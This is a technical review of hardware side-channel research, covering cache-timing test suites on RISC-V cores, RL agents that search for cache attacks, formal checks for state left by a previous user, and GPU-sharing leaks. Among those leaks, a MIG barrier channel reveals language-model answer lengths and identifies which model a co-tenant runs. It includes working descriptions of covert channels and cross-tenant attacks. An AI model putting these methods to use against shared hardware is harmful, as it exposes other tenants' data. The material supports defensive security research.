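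Deng and colleagues take a negative test to mean that the channel is probably absent or too noisy to observe. In a positive test, the difference may come from a prefetcher (which loads data before a program requests it) or a buffer rather than from the cache. An attacker can still use such a leak, and repairing only the cache will not remove it.

### RISC-V processors and the weakness of the score

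RISC-V is an open processor standard that any company can implement. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* adapted the suite and ran it on three commercial cores, T-Head's C910 and SiFive's U54 and U74.

The researchers had to change the method. The original programs evict data by loading as many competing blocks as the cache set can hold, which works if the cache evicts the least recently used block. The SiFive cores evict at random and the C910 evicts the block that arrived first, so the researchers used an adjustable eviction procedure and tuned it by hand. They also used 2-megabyte memory pages, which make competing addresses easy to find but are less realistic on a machine with a full operating system. None of the three processors has a third cache level, so only 39 of the 66 timings apply. On the SiFive cores, ordinary programs also cannot flush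 the cache, which leaves 26.

| | C910 | U54 | U74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types found, out of 88 | 70 | 64 | 77 |
| Positive results in the 288 tests that all three could run | 87 | 148 | 177 |

The C910 has more leaking types than the U54, but far fewer positive results when both run the same tests. Much of the C910's score comes from the flush instruction, which the researchers recommend reserving for the most privileged software.

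The scores of the U54 and U74 differ by 13, even though their L1 caches have the same size and layout and their timings look alike. The additional types on the U74 appeared in only one or two variants each, and the researchers suspect that some are false positives. Because the score counts a type after a single positive variant, one such error can raise it. Fifty-eight types appeared on all three cores and six on none, and this overlap is probably more reliable than the individual scores.

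### Letting a program look for attacks

All these tests start from the list, so they cannot find an attack that the list leaves out. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAT*, used reinforcement learning instead. In this technique a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. They set it up as a guessing game against a simulated cache:

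- At the start of each game, the simulator picks a secret address for the victim.
- In each turn, the agent accesses one of its own addresses, flushes one (if the set-up allows it), triggers the victim's secret access, or guesses the secret. A guess ends the game.
- The agent's input, called the state, is a record of recent turns. For each turn it contains the action, whether the access was a hit or a miss, the turn's number and whether the victim has already run. The victim's own timing stays hidden.
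- A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1. Every other action costs 0.01, and exceeding the length limit costs much more.

A correct guess after six other actions thus earns 0.94. With two equally likely secrets, blind guessing earns nothing on average. The agent can do better only by taking actions whose hits and misses depend on the secret. A sequence of such actions is an attack, and the agent can learn one without being told how the cache works or what an attack looks like.

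The agent found working attacks in all 17 simulated set-ups, which differed in size, prefetching and the addresses available to the attacker and the victim. For Prime+Probe on a set of eight blocks, the agent needed about one million steps to find a working sequence, while Luo and colleagues estimate that random trial would take about 369 million.

They then let it train on three Intel Core processors, some of whose replacement policies are undocumented. Within several hours per case, it found attacks whose guesses were correct at least 99.3% of the time. Working out a replacement policy by hand can take 100 hours, not counting the time to design an attack. The conditions were favourable because attacker and victim ran in one process on one core and used a single cache set. In all seven cases, the attack exploited the order in which the cache's blocks had been used, which the 17 states of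 the three-step model do not include.

The agent also defeated the PL cache. An earlier formal analysis, based on a simplified model, had found this design secure if attacker and victim share no addresses. In the agent's attack, the victim's locked data stays in place and evicts nothing. But when the victim uses that data, the replacement order changes, and the attacker can detect the change from whether a new block of its own can enter the cache. The list-based suite found a different flaw in the same design.

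A search without a list is still limited by its designers' choices. The simulated agent learns only whether an access hit or missed, so it could not discover the 32 types that require distinguishing more than two timings. Luo and colleagues trained it mainly on small caches and had to classify the attacks it found by hand. They say that the agent cannot prove a defence secure.

Training is also slow, and each run yields only one attack. Nakanishi and Akiyama (2025), in *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions*, found that 16% to 43% of the agent's actions, such as flushing data that was not there, left the simulated cache unchanged. They compared the cache before and after each action and deducted a small amount, such as 0.01 points, if nothing had changed, but they did not penalize triggering the victim or guessing.

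Training time fell modestly, by a geometric mean of 4.84% across the same 17 set-ups, with ten runs each. It fell in 11 of the set-ups, and the results ranged from 28% faster to 57% slower. In the slowest case, the victim could access any of eight addresses, and the attacker had to ensure beforehand that all eight were absent. Nakanishi and Akiyama suspect that the penalty discouraged the flushes that do this.

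They also list reading data that is already in the cache as a typical useless action. That is questionable if the cache tracks the order of use, since such a read changes what the cache will evict next. If the simulator's record of the cache omits this order, the penalty discourages the actions that worked on the Intel chips.

Their experiments also show why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. They stopped each run after 999 rounds of 3,000 actions if the agent had not reached a perfect record. In the largest set-up, training did not succeed within that limit, although Luo and colleagues had already found an attack on the same simulated cache. Someone who had seen only the failed training might have concluded the cache was safe.

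Reinforcement learning can also search for other kinds of leaks. In *μRL*, Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) let an agent assemble sequences of processor instructions on two generations of Intel chips to look for transient execution leaks. In these leaks, a processor runs instructions ahead of time and discards the results but leaves traces of secret data in the cache. The agent found several new leaking sequences. The instruction set has thousands of instructions, so a search can cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

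### How much a failed attack proves

Welch's t-test shows whether timings differ, but not how often an attack would succeed. Statistical model checking estimates that success rate for a known attack. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* repeats simulated attacks many times, records each as a success or a failure, and calculates a range for the true success rate. The calculation works for any number of runs and doesn't assume that the noise follows a particular distribution.

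One experiment used Prime+Probe against AES encryption. The attacker had 2,500 rounds before the key changed and succeeded only by guessing all 16 bytes of it. A second program added noise by reading random addresses. After 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate was 83% to 96% at the lowest noise level and 3% to 15% at the highest. After only 35 attacks, the interval at the highest noise level was 2% to 23%.

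If every attack fails, the formula is simple. After N failures in a row, the confidence that the true success rate is below F is

1 − (1 − F)^N.

About 28 failures with no successes are enough for 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10%, and about 298 are enough for 95% confidence that it is below 1%. More failures lower the bound but never bring it to zero.

The paper overstates one result in its comparison of two randomised caches. In 20 simulated runs of one design, Mirage, the attacker caused none of the evictions it was looking for. The researchers say they have at least 95% confidence that there will be none. By the formula above, 20 clean runs support only the claim that such evictions occur in fewer than about 14% of runs. Mirage may well be much safer than that, as its designers' mathematical analysis suggests.

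The method also assumes that the attacker follows a fixed strategy, but an attacker can adapt to a defence. Luo and colleagues trained a detector that caught 99.7% of textbook Prime+Probe attacks, then trained their agent against it. The detector caught only 0.3% of the agent's attacks. Even hundreds of failed textbook attacks would not have shown that the agent could evade the detector.

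## Searching a hardware design for state left behind by the previous user

Like caches, a chip's buffers, arbiters and configuration registers can hold traces of the previous user, but the list of 88 cache attacks does not cover them. A chip's designers can examine all of these parts together because they have its complete description. In October 2023, Orenes-Vera and colleagues published AutoCC, a method for doing this that requires no prior idea of which component might leak.

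Engineers describe a chip at the register-transfer level (RTL), in code that specifies what every register will contain on the next clock cycle, given the current contents and inputs. A property checker is a program that takes this code and a statement about it, called a property. According to *NeuroAbs* (2026), the checker either finds a counterexample, which is a run of the design that violates the property, or proves that the property holds. A proof covers all inputs, including those that nobody thought to test.

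### Two copies with different pasts

A design's state is the contents of all its flip-flops, registers and memory cells. Architectural state is the part that programs can read with instructions or that defines a program's context, such as the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. Everything else is microarchitectural state. The operating system replaces the architectural state whenever it switches programs, but it relies on the hardware to clear or partition the microarchitectural state.

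AutoCC turns the search for leaks into a property as follows:

1. It places two copies of the design side by side and starts both from the same reset state.
2. The checker gives each copy its own inputs for any number of cycles. The two runs represent victims that behave differently, perhaps because their secrets differ.
3. At the switch, the two copies must have the same architectural state, and any clearing mechanism must have finished in both.
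4. From then on, both copies receive identical inputs, which represent the spy's program.
5. The checker looks for any later cycle on which the outputs of the copies differ.

After the switch, the copies can differ only in microarchitectural state. If their outputs differ, some of that state must have survived and affected the spy, so the counterexample exposes a covert channel. The counterexample also contains the whole run, from the action that stored the information to the cycle in which it leaked, which helps the engineer find the cause.

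One leak that AutoCC found was in MAPLE, an open-source accelerator that fetches data from memory for a processor. Software can turn off MAPLE's TLB, the cache of address translations. The victim turned it off in one copy and left it on in the other. MAPLE's cleanup operation emptied the TLB between users but did not turn it back on. Identical requests from the spy could then cause a page fault, an error for a missing translation, in only one copy, which is enough to pass one bit.

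AutoCC compares the outputs of the two copies of the module rather than their architectural states. This works because a spy program that has read something different in one copy can send it out of the module a few instructions later, so the outputs will eventually differ too. Comparing outputs lets AutoCC generate the whole set-up from the module's interface in under a second. The engineer then has to specify which registers are architectural. Orenes-Vera and colleagues recommend adding them one by one, as counterexamples reveal them, because wrongly declaring a register equal in both copies would hide any leak through it.

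If a design has no signal that shows when clearing has finished, AutoCC can wait until the architectural state and interface signals have matched between the two copies for several consecutive cycles (four by default). It misses any difference that is visible only during those cycles, but such differences are harmless if the operating system takes at least that long to switch to the next program.

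### Bounded proofs and black boxes

Many checkers use bounded model checking. For a given number of cycles k, the checker builds a logical formula that has a solution only if some run of at most k cycles violates the property. If there is no solution, it increases k by one and tries again. A bounded proof of depth k therefore rules out counterexamples of up to k cycles, but a longer run may still leak. k must be large enough to fit the victim's action, the switch and the spy's observation.

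A bounded proof becomes a full proof once the search depth k reaches a completeness threshold. The number of possible states is a safe threshold, but a design with 100 bits of state can have 2^100 states, or about 10^30. A tighter threshold is the length of the shortest path between the two states that are furthest apart, but this length can be hard to compute. The run time grows exponentially with the size of the design and the search depth, so the checker may run out of time or memory long before k reaches a threshold. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023), which checks processors against a statement of what each instruction may leak, rules out bounded model checking even for simple open-source processors because their state spaces are too large.

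Engineers can shrink the problem by making caches and tables smaller, or by black-boxing a submodule, which means leaving it out and treating the wires to it as part of the design's interface. After the switch, the checker assumes that the signals from the black box are the same in both copies, and checks that the signals to it are the same too. It cannot detect a leak that begins inside the black box, so engineers have to check that submodule separately or ensure that something else clears its state.

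Separate checks can in principle add up to a guarantee for a larger design. Suppose two connected modules are each fully proven to produce equal outputs when their inputs after the switch are equal. If two copies of the combined design, given equal inputs, ever differed on a wire, the first wire to differ would be an output of one of the modules. That module's inputs would have been equal until then, so its proof rules out the difference.

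When the checker tests a module on its own, it can raise false alarms by feeding the module inputs that the rest of the chip would never send, such as a memory reply to a request the module never made. The engineer has to recognise these false alarms and add assumptions that exclude them. An assumption that is too strong can also exclude a real leak.

### What AutoCC found in four designs

Orenes-Vera and colleagues tested two RISC-V processor cores, the small Vscale and the much larger CVA6, and two accelerators, MAPLE and a unit for AES encryption. These are their main counterexamples:

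| Design | What the previous user left behind | Depth in cycles | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vscale | An interrupting instruction that stalls the next program | 9 | under 10 minutes |
| CVA6 | Invalid instruction-cache data that changes which address comes next | 76 | under 30 minutes |
| CVA6 | An address lookup that ended too early | 80 | under 6 hours |
| CVA6 | A data-cache line that survived clearing | 80 | under 6 hours |
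| MAPLE | Whether the TLB was on | 21 | under 30 minutes |
| MAPLE | The base address of an array | 23 | under 3 hours |
| AES unit | Unfinished requests in the pipeline | 42 | under 1 minute |

On Vscale, the first three counterexamples involved registers that an operating system would replace anyway. The next two came from instructions that were still in the pipeline at the switch. The researchers set these aside because the operating system's switching code has more instructions than the pipeline has stages, so it would push the old ones out. The checker then ran for 24 hours and reached a bounded proof of depth 21. Vscale has no caches and the deepest counterexample needed only nine cycles, so the researchers believe a longer run would have found nothing more, which is plausible but unproven.

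CVA6 was a harder test because researchers had already added an instruction, fence.t, that clears microarchitectural state between programs. One version clears the caches, the TLBs, the branch predictors and several smaller units. AutoCC found that a memory request still in progress at the switch could leave the instruction cache in a different internal state, which confirmed earlier evidence that this version was inadequate. The strictest version, microreset, clears all microarchitectural state and always takes the same time. Orenes-Vera and colleagues found the three counterexamples in the table there, although they had expected to find nothing relevant.

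In the first, the instruction cache reported a valid response after an error, although the data in it was meaningless. The next unit used one bit of this data, which changed the address of the next instruction. Returning zeros unless the cache has a hit removes the problem. The second was an ordinary design error. A unit that looks up address translations could go idle while a reply to it was still on its way. CVA6's maintainers accepted a correction.

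In the third case, a chain of cache and TLB misses that began just before clearing loaded a line into the data cache, and the line was still valid after clearing. The proposed fix is to wait for pending data-cache transactions before and after the cache writes its modified data to memory.

Rerunning the checker confirmed that the repairs removed the counterexamples. However, Orenes-Vera and colleagues report no full proof for CVA6. They had also shrunk its caches and disabled its floating-point unit, and according to the instructions published with their code, they did not pursue further counterexamples after the second repair. The repairs made CVA6 safer, but other leaks may remain.

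The second MAPLE leak carried far more data than the first. MAPLE's cleanup did not reset the register that holds an array's starting address. A Trojan in the victim's program could set this address according to one byte of a secret. When the next user, the spy, requested the array's first element, MAPLE returned an element that depended on that byte. In a simulation of a complete chip, the spy recovered 128 bits in 112,000 clock cycles, or 7,000 cycles per byte. The spy reads the secret from the returned data without using a clock, so adding noise to timers would not help.

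MAPLE's maintainers patched both registers. On chips that already exist, software could close the two channels by writing the reset values during cleanup. The researchers had also found a counterexample caused by old requests in MAPLE's output buffer, but they assumed this buffer to be empty at the switch and moved on. A system that does not guarantee this may still have the leak. (For the TLB leak, their text gives a depth of 14 and a run time of 28 seconds, in conflict with their own table, which has the figures above.)

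The AES unit has a 40-stage pipeline and no way to clear it. If the victim's requests are still in the pipeline when the unit switches to the spy, their results appear during the spy's turn. The designers evidently expected a new user to wait for the old requests to finish. When Orenes-Vera and colleagues required the pipeline to be empty at the switch, the checker reached a full proof in five hours, the only full proof for any of the four designs. The proof is useful only if whoever builds the unit into a chip knows about this condition and enforces it.

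### Choosing what to clear

Clearing all state takes time and slows the next program, which starts with empty caches and untrained predictors. Orenes-Vera and colleagues propose two algorithms for finding a minimal set of state to clear.

The first method starts with an empty list. The engineer runs the checker, traces the counterexample to the register that caused it, adds that register to the list, and repeats until the checker finds no more counterexamples. The work on MAPLE followed this pattern. The researchers added the TLB setting to the existing cleanup, then traced another counterexample to the base address.

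The second approach starts with a design that clears all microarchitectural state and has a security proof. The engineer removes one register from the list of registers to clear and reruns the checker. If the proof still holds, the register stays off the list. Otherwise, it goes back on. The engineer needs to test only registers whose clearing slows the machine, because sparing the others has no benefit.

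The two algorithms can give different answers. Suppose an output is 1 only if two leftover bits, p and q, are both 1, so clearing either bit closes the channel. The first algorithm finds a counterexample in which p is 1 in one copy and 0 in the other, while q is 1 in both. The engineer adds p to the list, and the next run finds nothing. The second algorithm starts with both bits on the list. If the engineer removes p first, the proof still holds. Removing q as well produces a counterexample, so the engineer puts q back. The first list therefore contains p and the second contains q, and neither result depends on which bit is easier to clear. The first algorithm can also leave an unnecessary entry on its list if a register added later also closes an earlier channel.

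Both algorithms need the checker to finish, and with large designs the engineer has to decide when a bounded proof is deep enough. Accepting too shallow a proof is particularly risky in the second algorithm, because that algorithm removes existing protection. With a limit of 21 cycles, it would have taken MAPLE's base address off the list, since that leak needs 23 cycles to appear.

*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), which led to CVA6's microreset, criticises earlier work for identifying vulnerable components and then clearing only those, which makes it difficult to claim that all channels are closed. A list from AutoCC is better founded because it comes with a proof, but only for what the proof covers.

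### When clearing takes a variable time

AutoCC's third step requires clearing to finish on the same cycle in both copies. This excludes any case in which one victim makes clearing take longer than another does, so information can leak undetected through the duration of clearing. Ge and colleagues found this kind of leak when a processor empties its data cache.

The remedy is to require equal architectural states when clearing starts instead of when it ends. Clearing then counts as part of the spy's run, and the checker reports any difference in how long clearing takes. The usual hardware fix is to pad the clearing time. *fence.t.s* (2024) describes how fence.t writes modified cache data back to memory, clears the core's memories and flip-flops, and then waits until the worst-case time has passed. The paper applies the approach to an open-source version of the C910, one of the cores on which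 researchers ran the suite of cache attacks.

*Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) designs fence.t to clear only state inside one core, on the grounds that the system can spatially partition everything outside it. The operating system has to set up that partition and issue fence.t at the right moment.

AutoCC assumes that the operating system is correct. If the operating system fails to replace an architectural register, AutoCC will not find the leak, because the engineer has declared that register equal in both copies. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) addresses the software half of the problem with proofs about an operating system that partitions some hardware state and clears the rest. Those proofs depend on the hardware clearing what it should.

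### Unique Program Execution Checking

Five years before AutoCC, *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018) used two copies of a design to study a different threat. Its method, UPEC, checks whether an attacker's program can leak a secret in memory that it is not allowed to read. The copies start with the same microarchitectural state and memory contents, except for the secret, and run the same program. The design is secure if the architectural state of the two copies matches on every clock cycle. No victim program has to run, since the attacker's own forbidden instructions trigger the leak.

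One example is the Orc attack, in which a program tries to read a secret and use it as an address. The processor blocks the read, but by then the cache may already have received a request for that address. If the request falls on the same cache line as an unfinished write, the processor stalls for a few cycles, and the delay reveals part of the secret. The standard version of RocketChip, an open-source RISC-V design, does not have this flaw, but changing 17 of its about 250,000 lines introduced it. The modified design was slightly faster and passed all the functional tests, but UPEC found the leak in three minutes.

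Orenes-Vera and colleagues write that UPEC does not consider leakage through execution time. This appears mistaken, because UPEC's definition covers every clock cycle and Orc is a timing attack. The important differences are what varies between the copies and where the search starts. AutoCC varies the victim's entire past and starts from reset, so a deep leak requires a long search. UPEC varies one secret and starts from an arbitrary state, which represents every possible history at once, so any spread of the secret into the processor's internal registers shows within a single cycle.

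UPEC reports this spread as a propagation alert, which is not necessarily a leak, and issues a leakage alert only if the secret affects architectural state. For each propagation alert, the engineer has to prove by induction that the secret can go no further. On the original RocketChip, with the secret only in main memory, UPEC raised no alerts and completed its proof in 35 minutes. With the secret in the cache as well, it raised 20 propagation alerts, and the analysis took ten person-days. Because the starting state is arbitrary, the engineer also has to exclude states that the chip can never reach.

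*FastPath* (Deutschmann, Meza and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the manual effort by first simulating the design with labels that show where secret data travels, then using the result to set up the proof. It cut manual refinement by 36% to 100% compared with a purely formal method, and found a previously unknown leak in cv32e40s, a processor intended for security applications.

*MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (Müller, Duque Antón et al., 2023) extended UPEC to a whole microcontroller with more than five million state variables, and found a leak that undermines the assumption that users who take turns cannot interfere with each other. The attacker starts a job on an accelerator, which keeps writing to memory after the processor has switched to the victim. The victim's own memory accesses delay these writes. When the attacker's turn comes again, the accelerator's progress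 reveals how many accesses the victim made. Moving the victim's sensitive data to a separate memory and restricting which devices could reach it closed the leak. UPEC then proved the chip secure against this class of attacks in three rounds, each taking between 58 seconds and almost three hours.

For some accelerators, a proof that starts from an arbitrary state can also check for leaks from the previous user, as AutoCC does. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) starts two copies of a design in different arbitrary states, gives them the same inputs, and requires their registers and outputs to agree as the inputs move through the design. The method targets malicious circuits that wait for a trigger, but a design that passes also cannot carry information from one user's inputs to the next user's results.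 The proof has no depth limit. It suits accelerators whose results depend only on the current input, and would raise alarms on one that deliberately keeps data between requests.

### How far this has reached AI accelerators

Chip companies already use formal tools on AI hardware, but mainly for purposes other than finding leftover state. *The Next Frontiers of Formal Verification*, a set of industry slides, describes how widely these tools are used to check the arithmetic of processors, GPUs and AI chips. A multiplier can pass such a check and still leave the previous user's numbers in a buffer. *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network* used formal checks to find malicious circuits planted for the study in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

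Work on leaks from AI chips is more recent. *Security Risks in AI Accelerators* (Ali, Deutschmann and colleagues, 2025) applied formal verification to RTL flaws that could let somebody steal a model. Stealing a model's weights is a different problem from leakage between tenants using the same model, although both can start with data left in a buffer.

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language models to identify threats, write properties and generate tests for hardware. Its case study examines a module of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source AI accelerator, that forwards configuration requests to the accelerator's other units. An automated workflow sent the module 31 requests without any proof of privilege. Monitors recorded the module forwarding 30 of them. The remaining request went to an address with no corresponding unit.

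This outcome was almost inevitable because the request format has no field for the sender's privileges. Hasan and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to the module, since the surrounding chip may filter requests before they arrive. The study tests access control by simulation. It does not search for leftover state or prove anything about leakage.

*Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* (ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues, 2024) presents Dolma, a design that protects leftover data by labelling it instead of clearing it. Dolma modifies Gemmini, an open-source accelerator for matrix multiplication. Each row of a matrix carries a tag that identifies its owner, and results inherit the tag. The hardware stops any operation that would combine the secrets of two owners. Tags stay attached to data in the accelerator's internal memory, so the next program to run cannot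 extract what it finds there. Rows from different customers can pass through the multiplier one directly after another. In the largest configuration tested, Dolma slowed image classification by 4.4% and used about 17% more power and circuitry.

A computer-checked proof shows that an accelerator of this kind does not leak tagged data. However, the proof covers a mathematical model of Dolma, not its RTL, so it would not catch a register that the engineers forgot to tag. Gemmini is also an easier case because its timing does not depend on the values it multiplies. Accelerators that skip zeros to save time would need extra protection. ElAtali and colleagues leave GPUs to future work.

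GPUs are much larger than any of the designs in these studies, and *NeuroAbs* (2026) still describes circuit size as a major obstacle to property checking. NVIDIA also keeps the RTL of its data-centre GPUs private, so customers and outside researchers cannot run these searches on the chips that serve most large models.

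## What GPU partitioning separates and what stays shared

Researchers who can't see a GPU's RTL have to start by listing the components they know about. They then work out which ones two users share and test whether one user's activity changes what the other can measure. The results depend on how the users share the GPU, and NVIDIA offers four ways to do so. All four separate programs from one another but do not separate the prompts that a serving engine batches into one program, so they matter mainly to customers who rent part of a GPU and run their own software on it.

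### Four ways to share a GPU

By default, programs sharing a GPU take turns, which is called time slicing. Each program runs in a context, the GPU's equivalent of a process, with its own address space. A hardware scheduler gives all the compute cores to one context at a time. Programs therefore can't contend for the cores, but the caches and TLBs keep their contents across a switch, so traces of one program can remain during the next program's turn.

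Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run at once inside one shared context. An operator can limit each program's share of the streaming multiprocessors and memory, but these quotas don't tie a program to particular hardware. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that programs under MPS still share the scheduling hardware, memory bandwidth, caches, and the engines that process video and images. MPS works only for programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing. Graphics programs run outside MPS and take turns on the GPU with the MPS group.

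Virtual GPUs (vGPUs) let several virtual machines (VMs) share one GPU. Each VM gets a fixed part of the GPU's memory, and the VMs take turns on the compute cores. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes three policies for these turns. The default policy lets the VMs compete for time, another divides time equally among the VMs that are switched on, and the third reserves a constant proportion for each VM. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud rent out VMs with vGPUs.

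MIG divides the hardware itself, so each instance has its own streaming multiprocessors, L2 cache slices, memory controllers, memory channels, and ports on the crossbar, the network that connects the cores to the L2 cache. Instances run in parallel, with up to seven on an H100. NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020 with the A100 and offers it only on server GPUs. Jin and colleagues note that MIG instances don't support graphics, so virtual desktops have to use vGPU.

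| | Time slicing | MPS | vGPU | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cores | All of them, in turns | Common, with quotas | All of them, in turns | Separate |
| GPU memory | Common pool | Common pool, with quotas | Fixed part for each VM | Separate, with own controllers |
| L2 cache | Common, not cleared between turns | Common | Common, not cleared between turns | Separate slices |
| PCIe link to the CPU | Common | Common | Common | Common |

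### What the length of a turn reveals

Having programs take turns on a GPU is a standard remedy for contention, but a program with little to do ends its turn early, so the length of its turn depends on its workload. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) builds a side channel on this dependence.

NVIDIA has not fully disclosed how long a turn can last, so the researchers measured it. They timed an empty loop on an RTX 3080, first alone and then beside another program, and gradually lengthened the loop. Loops of up to 2 milliseconds took about the same time in both cases. From 2.1 milliseconds, the loop took longer beside the other program because the scheduler interrupted it to give that program a turn. Every 2 milliseconds or so of extra length added another delay. A turn therefore lasts about 2 milliseconds at most, and two other GPU models had the same limit.

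The attack uses a loop of 2.5 milliseconds, slightly too long for one turn. The scheduler runs most of the loop, switches to the victim, and then returns to finish the rest. The total time is

2.5 ms + the victim's turn + about 0.2 ms of overhead.

A measurement of 3.2 milliseconds therefore means that the victim used the GPU for 0.5 milliseconds. The attacker runs the loop repeatedly to record the lengths of the victim's turns in order. The loop uses almost no memory or arithmetic, so dividing the cache wouldn't stop the attack, and a detector for unusual cache activity would probably miss it.

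In one test, the victim trained one of 20 known image-recognition models. Networks with more layers or filters usually produced longer repeating patterns of turns. A classifier trained on earlier recordings identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.40%, a measure that combines how often its guesses are right with how many of the true cases it finds. It did almost as well when the victim used training images that the attacker had never recorded. Kim and colleagues call this model recovery, but the term overstates the result because the classifier only picks an architecture from a list and doesn't extract any weights. It would also mislabel a model that wasn't on the list.

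Running one to three other programs on the GPU weakened the attack considerably, lowering its average F1 score to 73.74%. The score was about 86% if the attacker made the training recordings with the same number of background programs, and as low as 50.16% if the number differed. The lower figures are probably more realistic for a busy shared machine, where the number of programs keeps changing, although an attacker can often look up how many are running.

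In a second test, the attack identified which of 200 websites the victim had opened in Chrome. Its top prediction was correct 92.11% of the time under default scheduling and 93.56% with MPS on. MPS didn't prevent the attack because browsers draw pages through graphics interfaces, which MPS doesn't cover. The attack would fail between two CUDA programs under MPS because they don't take turns on the GPU, but they do share caches and bandwidth.

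An operator could close the channel by making every turn equally long, even when a program doesn't need all of it. The same padding hides a variable clearing time, but it wastes GPU time in both cases. Kim and colleagues also suggest MIG but didn't test it.

NVIDIA acknowledged the finding and said that such leaks are difficult to eliminate without a significant loss of performance. It advised users with highly sensitive work to use MIG or its Confidential Compute feature to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU. The three graphics cards in the study don't have MIG.

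### A leak across MIG's separate caches

MIG also leaks information. NVIDIA's H100 documentation describes cache side channels as mitigated, and *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) checks this claim on an H100 with two instances.

Gu and colleagues first tested whether activity in one instance could evict another's data from the L2 cache, which Prime+Probe requires. Reading memory, writing memory and launching kernels, the functions that a program runs on the GPU, never did. The only exception was ending a context, which made the GPU flush the L2 cache of every instance. They consider this hard to exploit because contexts usually end only when an application closes.

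The partition therefore keeps stored data separate. The researchers then looked for other kinds of interference. In one GPU instance, they ran a loop that hardly accesses memory and counted its L2 cache requests with NVIDIA's profiler. The count was about 2,000 when the other instance was idle and about 43,000 when it was launching kernels continuously. Copying or freeing memory in the other instance had a similar effect, while ordinary reads and writes had none.

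Almost all of the extra requests were memory barriers. A barrier makes a thread complete its earlier memory operations before it starts any later ones, so that other threads see the results in the right order. It can apply to a small group of threads, the whole GPU or the whole system. When the researchers issued barriers directly, only the two wider kinds showed up in the other instance.

The proposed explanation is that NVIDIA's driver issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel or manages memory, and that each barrier triggers an operation in the L2 slices of all instances. The measurements fit this explanation well, but it remains an inference because NVIDIA doesn't publish the chip's design.

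Ordinary users often can't run the profiler, but an attacker can time memory reads instead, because barriers also slightly slow reads in other instances. With about 12,000 threads reading at once, kernel launches in the other instance slowed ordinary reads by 0.6% on average, too little to recognise reliably in a single measurement. A special read instruction, which seems to enforce a stricter order, slowed by 0.7%, or about 11 clock cycles in 1,570. Its timing varies much less, so the researchers could clearly separate measurements with and without barriers.

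To use this as a covert channel, a sender launches kernels for a 1 and stays idle for a 0. Gu and colleagues report the channel's capacity, which corrects the raw rate R for errors:

C = R × (1 − H(e)), with H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Here e is the fraction of bits that arrive wrong. If 10% are wrong, H(e) is 0.47 and just over half of the raw rate remains. Sending faster raises R but eventually causes more errors. The capacity peaked at 1.57 kilobits per second and fell to 0.77 when two other programs were launching kernels 3,000 times per second.

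The channel also works without a cooperating sender, because running a language model launches many kernels. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, needed about 19,000 launches for one answer. The signal is weak during prefill, when each kernel processes the whole prompt and takes relatively long, so launches are less frequent. It is stronger during decode, which launches short kernels in quick succession. The attacker can see when decode starts and ends and can calculate the length of the answer from its duration.

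For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, the estimated output length was exactly right 97.4% of the time. Each token took nearly 60 milliseconds, so a difference of one token was easy to detect. A faster serving engine would make that difference smaller. Prompt length is harder to determine because some models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, finish prefill too quickly. The attack doesn't reveal any text, but the two lengths together can suggest the type of task, since summarization tasks tend to have long inputs and short outputs. In a separate test, a classifier identified which of 20 language models was running with an F1 score of 94.28%.

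The attack on answer lengths assumes that the model handles one request at a time. If it handles several at once, the attacker can see that some answers have ended but can't match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that customers mostly use MIG for light workloads, in which single requests are common. This is plausible for personal use, but not for a provider that uses continuous batching to fill its GPUs.

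The newer H200 leaked in the same way as the H100. On the older A100 and A30, direct barriers also crossed between instances, so the covert channel worked. However, launching a kernel didn't trigger any barriers on these GPUs, so the attacks on language models failed. In this respect, the second generation of MIG leaks more than the first, even though NVIDIA designed the second to support confidential computing. Gu and colleagues couldn't test MIG and confidential computing together because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported both at once.

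The researchers reported the leak to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA requested a three-month embargo, which it lifted in October, and gave no details of any plan to fix Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. It said that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate MIG instances more strongly, which makes the signal harder to distinguish from noise. The researchers did not test a Blackwell GPU. If the signal is only weaker, an attacker may be able to compensate by averaging more measurements, though this would make the channel slower.

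Customers can hide their activity by issuing random barriers from a second instance, which they would have to rent, or by merging short kernels into longer ones. Merging takes a lot of engineering, especially for software that relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

### Clocks, media engines and the PCIe link

Other leaks come from parts of the GPU that the sharing mode doesn't divide. Miao and colleagues examined several such parts outside the compute cores, including the GPU's memory clock. On an RTX 3080 under MPS, this clock runs at 405 MHz when the GPU is idle and at 9,251 MHz while any program runs a kernel, even an empty one. Ordinary users can read the frequency through NVIDIA's monitoring library, so a sender can encode data in how long it keeps the frequency high. This covert channel carries only 0.5 bits per second, so sending a 128-bit key would take more than four minutes. Dividing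 the memory between users doesn't close the channel, because one clock drives all the memory.

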